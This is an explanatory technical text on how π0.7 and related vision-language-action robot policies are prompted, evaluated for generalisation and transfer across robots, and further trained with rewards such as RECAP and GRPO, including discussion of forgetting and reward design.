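### What π0.7 receives as a prompt

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, uses one policy for all its tasks, so the prompt has to select the behaviour. Earlier versions received a short description of the task. Ai and colleagues added other information about what the robot should do and how.

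| Part of the prompt | Example for the mug | Source when the robot is running |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Tidy the kitchen" | The user |
| Subtask | "Put the mug on the shelf" | A second model or a person |
| Subgoal images | The mug on the shelf, seen from up to three cameras | An image-generating model |
| Speed | 500 steps | Set to a fast but realistic value for the task |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | Always 5 |
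| Mistake | False | Always false |
| Control mode | Joint positions | Chosen for the task |

"Speed" is the length of an attempt in control steps, rounded to the nearest 500. At 50 commands a second, 500 steps would take ten seconds. The software sets "speed" to a length that about 85% of the recordings of that task exceeded. New subgoal images arrive whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it has not.

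The speed, quality and mistake labels let the policy learn from poor demonstrations, failures and attempts by earlier policies. Without labels, a policy learns a mixture of everything in its data:

$$\pi(a \mid o, \ell) = \sum_q p(q \mid o, \ell)\,\pi(a \mid o, \ell, q),$$

where $q$ is the quality of the recording. If 30% of the recordings show a careless grip on the mug, the policy will tend to grip it carelessly about 30% of the time. A policy trained with labels can learn the careful and careless grips separately, and the prompt then asks for quality 5. The software can also exaggerate the effect of the labels at run time, much as Fang and colleagues exaggerated the effect of an instruction.

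Training randomly omits parts of the prompt so that the policy can work without them. For example, only a quarter of the training examples include subgoal images. Training is faster on the examples with images, because predicting a motion is much easier when the policy has an image of where it will lead.

### New rooms and unusual wording

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in sequence, such as to move objects, use furniture or clean up spills. The rooms were messy and offered many possible tasks, so the policy could not easily infer the right one from the scene.

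π0.7 followed far more of these instructions than π0.5 or π0.6, the version in between. The score counts individual instructions, which makes it more lenient than Figure's measure, because one error does not spoil the whole sequence.

The researchers also varied how they referred to objects. All three models could follow ordinary instructions such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 was considerably better than the others when the instruction referred to something "I would use to eat soup", or to the fruit on the largest plate. These instructions are harder than the paraphrases in LIBERO-Para because the robot has to work out which object the user means.

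Subgoal images improved the results further. The model that generates them had learned from a broad range of web images and video, so some of the language understanding in these tests came from that model rather than from π0.7.

### Reversing a habit

On LIBERO-CF, π0.5 usually did the old task when given a new instruction in a familiar scene. Ai and colleagues built two similar tests for π0.7.

In the training data for clearing a table, the robot put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In one test, the researchers told it to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. In the other, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the researchers had collected data only for the opposite direction.

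π0.7 did much better than the earlier models on both. For the microwave task, however, it needed subgoal images to succeed. The words alone apparently did not overcome the habit of carrying food to the microwave, whereas a picture of the food in the fridge gave the policy a target that did not fit the habit.

These results suggest that more varied data and prompts can make policies less likely to ignore instructions. But two reversed tasks are a small sample, and they don't show whether π0.7 would obey a prohibition or adjust when someone corrects it partway through a task.

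### New tasks and spoken coaching

π0.7 could do several short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected robot data. It pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped headphones with a cloth and spun a desk fan. It performed about equally well with and without subgoal images.

Longer tasks were too difficult to request in one sentence. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer has several stages and can take the robot up to five minutes. Ai and colleagues therefore had a person coach the robot with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato".

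With this help, π0.7 could load and empty an air fryer and toast a bagel. It did much better than the earlier models, which often could not follow the individual steps. Physical Intelligence's own robot data contained no attempts at these tasks, although videos of people and data from other organisations showed similar appliances.

The coaching also provided training data for the second model, which chooses subtasks by predicting the coach's next instruction from the camera images, the overall task and the instructions so far. On five new tasks, this model guided π0.7 about as successfully as the live coach had. Nobody had to steer the arms remotely or write a reward function.

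This makes adding a task much easier, but the coach still supplies the order of the steps, which is an important part of the solution. The policy also has to know movements that work for each step. If a jar had a catch that needed an entirely unfamiliar motion, telling the robot to "open the catch" would probably not be enough.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training. On new tasks, or familiar tasks on a robot that has no data for them, it typically succeeds 60% to 80% of the time. The best policy in the LocoManiLab comparison dropped much further on unseen tasks, but that benchmark used humanoid robots and different tasks, so the two drops are not directly comparable.

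### Folding a shirt with different arms

One question is whether a policy trained on data from one robot doing a task and a second robot doing other things can do that task on the second robot.

Transferring a task to a new robot was easiest when several kinds of robot had already demonstrated it. All three Physical Intelligence models (π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7) could set a table on a robot that had supplied no data for that task. They differed more when the training data came from one very different robot. When only the large UR5e arms had supplied data for putting a bag in a backpack or organising plastic containers, π0.5 did poorly on a smaller robot, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well. π0.7 was clearly the best at putting a shirt in a bag with a single UR5e arm after learning from a smaller two-armed robot.

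The bagging task required a different method as well as different joint movements. The smaller robot had used one arm to hold the bag open and the other to insert the shirt. On the UR5e, which has a longer reach, π0.7 picked up the shirt and placed it in the bag with one arm.

Shirt folding was the most demanding test because it needs a series of precise grasps. The training data came mostly from small, light robots, and none of it showed the UR5e arms folding laundry. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time on those arms.

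Ai and colleagues asked ten expert operators to try the same task by steering the UR5e arms. The operators averaged 375 hours' experience with various robots but had never folded a shirt with this one. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. They also completed slightly more of the task on average, 90.9% compared with 85.6% for π0.7.

These were the operators' first attempts, and they would probably improve with practice, but their result is a useful reference for how hard it is to transfer the skill without practice. π0.7 also adapted its grip. Operators of the smaller robots often approached the cloth at an angle to press it against the table, while π0.7 lowered the gripper vertically, which suits the UR5e arms better.

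π0.7 had already learned to control UR5e arms in other tasks, so only the combination of robot and task was new. A robot that is absent from the training data altogether would be a harder test. *RDT2* addresses this problem with a policy that is meant to control different robots without new training for each. Its training data include more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a handheld device. People can record in many homes this way, and the recordings are not tied to the joints of one robot arm.

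### Which ingredients helped

π0.7 differs from π0.5 in its size, data, memory and prompt, so comparing the two does not show what caused the improvement. Experiments that change one ingredient at a time are more informative.

| Change | Kind of test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Train π0.7 without speed, quality and mistake labels | Familiar tasks, such as making espresso | Worse on every task, especially in successes per hour |
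| Leave out recordings of earlier policies at work | The same familiar tasks | Worse on every task |
| Remove the 20% of π0.7's robot data with the most varied tasks | New short tasks | Much worse than removing a random 20% |
| Train Helix 2.5 without Index | Familiar chores in new homes | Success falls from 56% to 8% |

The third experiment is the clearest evidence that variety in the data helps with new tasks. Both reduced versions of π0.7 had the same amount of data, so quantity cannot explain the difference. Helix 2.5's result is larger, but it doesn't separate variety from quantity, because the policy without Index had less of both.

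Figure also trained policies on one, two, four and eight times a base amount of Index data. According to 极客公园, errors in predicting the robot's next action fell with each doubling, and extrapolating from the first three policies gave the fourth's error to within 0.54% of the total range. This is promising for anyone deciding whether to collect more data, but lower prediction error may not mean more completed chores, because a small error may ruin a grasp while a larger one in mid-air may have no effect.

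*Quality labels* determine whether some of the extra data are useful. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by speed and quality, then trained policies on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on the whole set. With labels, performance kept improving as the data grew. Without them, performance could get worse because the added recordings were of lower quality. The tests used familiar tasks, so they show that labels help a policy learn from data of mixed quality, but not that labels directly improve performance on new tasks.

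*Pretraining on web images and text* does not seem to be necessary for working in new homes. Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model, but Helix 2.5 started from random weights and learned only from Index before its task training. Such pretraining probably matters more for understanding unfamiliar words. Web data helped RT-2 to generalise, and an instruction about eating soup requires knowledge that arm movements alone are unlikely to provide. All the versions of π0.7 in these experiments kept the pretrained backbone, so the experiments don't measure its contribution.

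The contribution of language itself is also hard to isolate. Coaching comes closest to a direct comparison, because it tests the same policy with different instructions. The policy could not cook a sweet potato from one request but could follow the individual steps, so more detailed instructions clearly helped in that case. But a policy needs varied training to understand those instructions, and the earlier models did badly with the same coaching.

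Subgoal images were essential for moving food from the microwave to the fridge, and they helped with shirt folding, coaching and unusual references to objects. They made little difference to the new short tasks. They seem to help most when the policy can perform the necessary movements but has trouble selecting them from the instruction alone.

### Evaluations by other laboratories

The developers of π0.7 and Helix 2.5 chose the test tasks for their own policies. Even if the evaluations were fair, different tasks could have given quite different success rates.

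Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025), in *RoboArena*, proposed a way for laboratories to share the work of evaluating policies. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same robot platform, DROID, but did not have to reproduce a fixed set of tasks or scenes. They compared seven general-purpose policies in pairs, over more than 600 evaluations.

Fixed tests require every laboratory to copy the same objects, lighting and positions, and developers can tune a policy to them. RoboArena requires only that both policies in a pair face the same conditions. One laboratory could tell its pair to put a mug on a shelf, another could tell its pair to put a towel in a drawer, and both results would help rank the policies. Atreya and colleagues found that these paired comparisons produced more accurate rankings than conventional evaluation at one location.

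A ranking does not show whether the best policy is good enough to use, since a policy that succeeds in only 20% of trials can rank first if the others succeed less often. The number of comparisons also limits how finely the method can distinguish policies. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so 600 comparisons would give only about 29 per pair if evaluators spread them evenly.

RoboArena's 2025 results predate π0.7 and Helix 2.5. Outside tests of π0.5 have found serious weaknesses. In RoboFollow, for example, it made mistakes when objects swapped places. The researchers had fine-tuned π0.5 on their own simulated tasks, which may have made it narrower than the original. π0.7 may therefore not share these weaknesses, but its developer's own tests are not enough to rule them out.

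### When a task counts as unseen

Developers know where they recorded their training data, so they can easily keep a particular kitchen out of it, but it is much harder to be sure that a task is new. Ai and colleagues say that their data cover so many scenes and behaviours that related skills may appear under a different label or as an incidental part of another task.

A search of the training labels for "put the mug on the shelf" may find nothing even though the same movement appears in a recording labelled "tidy the kitchen", or in one where someone moves a mug to make room for a plate. A robot may also have learned to pull out an air fryer's basket from recordings of drawers. Whether that counts as the same skill as opening a drawer depends on how broadly one defines a skill.

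Evaluation data can also leak into training, since π0.7 learns partly from attempts by earlier policies. Ai and colleagues excluded all such attempts from their generalisation tests. Figure similarly did not use results from the 30 homes to choose the final version of its policies.

Even a small overlap is important when the dataset is large. 爱范儿 reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index pretraining data. But Figure's *Introducing Index* says that contributors have uploaded more than 16 million videos and are adding 30 minutes of video every second. At that rate, they upload 43,200 hours a day, and 1.9% of that is about 820 hours. The training set may be a different size, but a chore with a tiny share of it could still have many examples.

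Ai and colleagues argue that generalising to new tasks consists of recombining familiar skills. Whether the robot invented a motion or adapted one matters little to a user as long as a request is enough to get the job done, but it matters more for predicting where the robot will fail. If success depends on having similar examples in the data, the 60% to 80% range applies to tasks about as far from the data as the ones the researchers chose, and the robot could do much worse on more unusual tasks.

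One way to find out is to remove every recording that resembles a test task, retrain the policy and measure how much its success rate drops. The experiment with the most varied 20% of the data was a coarse version of this. Testing each task this way would require a separate training run for each and a reliable method of finding related recordings, such as those of drawers that might have helped the robot learn to operate air fryers.

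## Training instruction-following policies further with rewards

Figure's robots folded all four towels in only 62% of trials in unfamiliar homes. They needed more skill at carrying out the instruction, which a reward can help with. A clearer instruction would not have helped much, because there was no doubt about which task they were meant to do.

### What imitation leaves out

Behaviour cloning copies an operator's hesitations as well as their skill. Someone steering an arm remotely might pause for a second above a mug to check the gripper's position, and training then penalises the policy for not pausing. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, point out that a policy trained only by imitation can at best do as well as its demonstrations. It often does worse, because small errors can lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover.

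A reward scores the policy's own attempts by their results, so it can favour a faster or safer movement than the operators made. The reward is also much easier to write at this stage. In the earlier example, an untrained arm put the mug on the shelf about once in a million attempts. But a policy that already follows the instruction half the time will usually succeed within a few attempts, so a sparse reward gives it plenty to learn from. The engineer doesn't need extra terms to draw the gripper towards the mug, and can use the same reward for every task, as long as something can judge whether each attempt succeeded.

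### How π∗0.6 learns from its own attempts

π∗0.6 is a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.6, with one extra input. Its training method, called RECAP, starts with a person labelling each attempt as a success or failure. These labels determine the reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

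where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. The robot therefore loses a point for every step it takes and many more if it fails.

The second stage trains a *value function* $V$, a network that predicts the total reward still to come from the camera images and the instruction. In a successful attempt, this total is minus the number of steps left. The value function is a smaller vision-language model than the policy, with a 670-million-parameter backbone. Amin and colleagues use one network for all the tasks, so they rescale its predictions to lie between −1 and 0, based on the length of the longest attempt at each task.

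The third stage uses the value function to judge individual actions. The *advantage* of an action measures how much better things went over the next $N$ steps than the value function had predicted:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}, \ell) - V(o_t, \ell).$$

Suppose the value function predicts that the mug task will take another 400 steps, so $V = -400$ before rescaling. The rewards over the next 50 steps, or one second, add up to $-50$. The advantage then depends on how many steps the value function predicts are left at the end of that second.

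| What happens in that second | Steps left afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper takes a firm hold of the handle | 300 | −50 − 300 + 400 = 50 |
| The arm makes ordinary progress | 350 | −50 − 350 + 400 = 0 |
| The gripper hovers beside the mug | 400 | −50 − 400 + 400 = −50 |
| The gripper knocks the mug over | 600 | −50 − 600 + 400 = −250 |

Hovering, which earned so much under the badly weighted reward, now counts against the robot.

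Finally, the software compares each advantage with a threshold for that task and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. The policy trains on all the recordings, good and bad, much as in ordinary behaviour cloning. When the robot is carrying out a task, the input always includes "Advantage: positive".

To see why this improves the policy, suppose that 30% of recorded grasps take the mug by the handle and 70% by the rim. If 80% of the handle grasps and 20% of the rim grasps have a positive label, the policy will choose the handle with probability

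$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 63\%.$$

The robot can then collect new attempts with this better policy and repeat the process. The label is similar to π0.7's quality label, but a network assigns it based on results, separately for each moment of an attempt.

Amin and colleagues chose RECAP partly because standard reinforcement learning algorithms need the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for a policy that uses flow matching. On a shirt-folding task, they used the same data to train policies with PPO and with a method that weights good actions more heavily. Both policies completed far fewer successful folds per hour than the one trained with RECAP.

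### Gains in speed and reliability

RECAP first trains the policy and value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks. It then adapts them to one task, using demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake, and the software labels all these corrections as positive. Corrections help with large errors, but they interrupt the robot and vary in quality, so they do little to make it faster. After each round of data collection, training restarts from the general model instead of the latest task-specific one, to prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds.

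Tests of the method covered laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes. After a policy had learned from demonstrations of the task, learning from its own attempts more than doubled its successes per hour for espresso and for varied laundry. It also roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% for every task except varied laundry.

Fewer failures can explain only a small part of the gain for espresso. If halving the failures raised success above 90%, the earlier policy must already have succeeded about 80% of the time or more, so the robot must also have become much faster.

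The policies improved with a modest amount of practice. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections. Success passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly increased speed. Over both rounds, successes per hour rose by 50%. Assembling boxes used more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Successes per hour fell after the first round but reached twice the original rate after the second.

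A reward can also correct a specific error that a policy often makes. In one test, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centred and faced up, and the shirt started in a position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, without any further demonstrations of the correct fold.

### Rewarding success alone in simulation

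Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, used an even simpler reward, 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. They trained a modified OpenVLA-OFT in simulation with GRPO, an algorithm that needs no value function. It makes several attempts from the same starting position and compares each one's reward $R_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

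If two of the eight attempts in a group succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58, so training makes the actions in the two successes more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues therefore left such groups out and made the policy's actions more random during practice, which produced more groups with mixed results.

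| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 12 two-armed tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Four tasks on real arms, after training only in simulation | 17.5% | 38.5% |

In the second row, reinforcement learning made up for nearly all the missing demonstrations. But the policy has to succeed sometimes before it can improve. On five RoboTwin tasks, a policy given no demonstrations of them succeeded 0% of the time both before and after reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000 it raised the rate from 28.2% to 50.4%.

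Because the reward did not depend on how the robot completed the task, the policy sometimes learned a method that was not in the demonstrations. In every demonstration of moving a can next to a pot, the arm gripped and lifted the can. After reinforcement learning, the arm pushed it instead. Li and colleagues see this as the discovery of a new strategy, and it works well if only the can's final position matters. Pushing a full mug of coffee might spill it, but a reward based only on the mug's final position would not discourage pushing.

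A reward of 1 or 0 also doesn't favour speed, except that attempts exceeding the time limit count as failures. *eRLT* (2026) instead gives −1 at every step until success, as RECAP does. A success at step 100 then scores −99, while a failure that uses all 240 steps scores −240. In *VLA-RL* (2025), which used a learned model of progress as the reward, attempts gradually became shorter during training.

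### Learned rewards in simulation and on real robots

A real kitchen has no automatic check for success, as a simulator does. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) adapted an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model to supply the reward from camera images. They trained three versions: one estimates progress from 0 to 1, one detects whether the task is complete, and one identifies which of two images is closer to the goal.

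They first used these rewards to train π0.5 with PPO on simulated tasks that had not contributed to the reward models' training.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 55.6% |
| Progress model | 58.9% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 53.4% |
| Sum of the three new models | 55.3% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The progress model produced about two-thirds as much gain as the simulator's reward. But these differences are small, and repeated evaluations of the same policy typically varied by about two percentage points. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward, so the rewards' ranking could change if they trained again. The failure of the summed reward illustrates that adding plausible terms together can make a reward worse.

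On real robots, the researchers used the progress model only to choose training data. The policy made 60 attempts at each task, and the model scored images from each attempt. The researchers included the best attempts more than once in the training data, trimmed others to end shortly after their point of highest progress, and discarded the rest. They then trained the policy by behaviour cloning.

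| Task | Before | After, with the progress model | After, with the unadapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 57% | 45% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 55% | 32% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 62% | 18% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 88% | 95% |

When the unadapted vision-language model chose the data, two of the four tasks got worse, so careless filtering can harm a policy that already works fairly well. These gains come from filtering data, so the earlier experiment in which π0 practised with Robometer's rewards is better evidence that a learned reward can guide practice on a real robot.

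### Whether this narrows the policy again

A policy that practises one task for hours might forget others or stop following instructions. Further training on demonstrations carries this risk. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a policy learned several new simulated tasks from expert demonstrations and succeeded at them 93% of the time. But its success rate on ten earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and on six of them it fell to zero. In another experiment, 30 demonstrations of "Pick up the green cube" were enough to make a policy rely more on the image and less on the words.

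*Breaking Lock-In* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that become fixed on the objects or target positions in a small set of new demonstrations. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) calls a similar failure "VLA-to-VA degradation", because the policy keeps vision and action but neglects language. This is the two-kitchens problem again, since the extra training may contain only one instruction per scene.

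The same reasoning applies to a reward. Rewarding a robot only for putting the mug on the shelf does nothing to preserve its response to the word "sink". Yet in most direct comparisons so far, reinforcement learning has done less damage than further imitation.

Li and colleagues trained policies on nine of the ten tasks in a LIBERO group and tested them on the tenth. They repeated this with three different held-out tasks in each of three groups. Further imitation and reinforcement learning both achieved over 90% success on the training tasks. Imitation reduced success on most of the held-out tasks, often to zero, while reinforcement learning increased it on all nine, in one case from 43.3% to 71.8%. LIBERO-Goal is the most relevant group because the scene alone doesn't reveal the task. In that group, success on all three held-out tasks immediately fell to zero with imitation but rose by 5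 to 15 percentage points with reinforcement learning.

According to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier work found that PPO gave substantially better results than imitation in unfamiliar situations that test a policy's understanding of objects and instructions, and in those that test how robustly it carries out a movement. However, PPO took much more resources to train, and the two methods were about equally robust when only the look of the scene changed.

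Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting directly in *Simple Recipe Works*. They trained a policy on one task after another, with rewards for success, without returning to earlier tasks or their data.

| LIBERO group | Success on the trained tasks | Average forgetting, in percentage points | Success on tasks left out of this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9% → 81.2% | 0.3 | 51.5% → 57.1% |
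| Object | 55.6% → 93.2% | 1.0 | 19.6% → 25.4% |
| Long | 83.0% → 89.8% | −2.4 (improved) | 83.4% → 86.6% |

Training on the tasks in sequence came within five points of training on all of them together. Methods for preventing forgetting mostly made the policy learn less. On the spatial tasks, for example, a method that limits changes to important weights reached only 66.1%.

Hu and colleagues attribute the result to three things, and found that removing any one of them increased forgetting considerably. The policy started from a large pretrained model. It learned *on-policy*, meaning from attempts by its current version, which presumably keeps each change close to what it already does. And the researchers used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a correction:

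$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices. If $W_0$ has 4,000 rows and columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 256,000 at rank 32. This limits how training can change the policy.

By contrast, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained vision-language models on a series of tasks and found serious forgetting with both reinforcement learning and imitation. Penalising departures from an earlier version of the model did not prevent forgetting, and it made new tasks harder to learn. The models answered questions rather than controlling robots, so the finding may not apply to robot policies. But it suggests that reinforcement learning does not reliably prevent forgetting, and that the robot results may depend on how similar LIBERO's tasks are to one another.

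A harder test would reward a policy only for putting the mug on the shelf, then, in the same kitchen, instruct it to put the mug in the sink. Li and colleagues' LIBERO-Goal experiment comes close, but it trained policies on nine different instructions in one scene, so they still had to follow the instructions to earn rewards.

Mixing in older tasks is a fairly dependable precaution against forgetting with either kind of training data. In *RECALL* (2026), policies that trained only on new recordings of recoveries from mistakes lost the ability to do tasks they had previously done well, while policies that also trained on the old data kept it. If the old data are unavailable, researchers can record the general policy doing earlier tasks before its new training begins. Another option is to leave the policy's weights unchanged, as *VLA Grounder* (2026) does, and train a separate language model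 to word the instruction to help the policy succeed.

### From specialists back to a generalist

Training a policy further on one task may make it worse at others, but some loss is acceptable if that policy isn't the final product. A developer can copy a general policy, give the copy an instruction such as "make espresso", and train it with a reward for success. The copy may forget how to fold towels as it learns. The developer can then label recordings of the copy with the espresso instruction and add them to the general training data, which also covers towel folding and other tasks.

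π0.7's training data included such recordings. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) applies the idea in simulation, where policies trained by reinforcement learning generate varied data for pretraining a general VLA.

In this arrangement, the instruction specifies the task, and training with the reward improves how the robot does it. The generalist doesn't need the reward, because it can learn from the specialist's recordings by behaviour cloning. Those recordings still need to be varied, because data from a specialist that practised with only one espresso machine show little about how to use another.

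### The reward engineering that remains

RECAP's reward has no weights for the distance to the mug or the height of the gripper, but its penalty for failure still involves a choice. Suppose a fast way of placing the mug takes 250 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a careful way takes 400 steps and succeeds 99% of the time. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the expected totals are roughly

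$$-(250 + 0.10\,C_{\text{fail}}) \quad\text{and}\quad -(400 + 0.01\,C_{\text{fail}}).$$

The fast way scores better when $C_{\text{fail}} = 1{,}000$ (−350 against −410), but the careful way scores better when $C_{\text{fail}} = 3{,}000$ (−430 against −550). A very small penalty would be worse still. If $C_{\text{fail}}$ were 100 and dropping the mug ended the attempt, a robot that dropped it after ten steps would lose about 110 points, far fewer than a robot that placed it properly.

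Someone also has to decide what counts as success. For π∗0.6, people rated each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the researchers combined these ratings into one label. The collar test shows how much the definition matters, since a policy that does well under a loose standard may often fail a strict one. A reward model can do some of this work, but the wrong-drawer experiments showed that its errors can lead the policy to learn the wrong behavior.

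Practice on a real robot also requires someone to crumple the shirt again or take the mug back down after each attempt. Amin and colleagues list these resets, along with labelling and corrections, as work their system still leaves to people. They also note that the robot explores very little beyond what its policy already tends to do, so an operator may have to demonstrate a better method if the robot never finds one.

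Safety needs separate attention because a reward for finishing quickly can encourage rough handling. A success label accounts for a cracked mug or a spill only if the person or model assigning it detects the damage and counts it as a failure. Even then, the robot learns from the damage only after causing it. Limits on speed and force in the robot's motor controller are a better safeguard during practice because they apply regardless of what the policy has learned.
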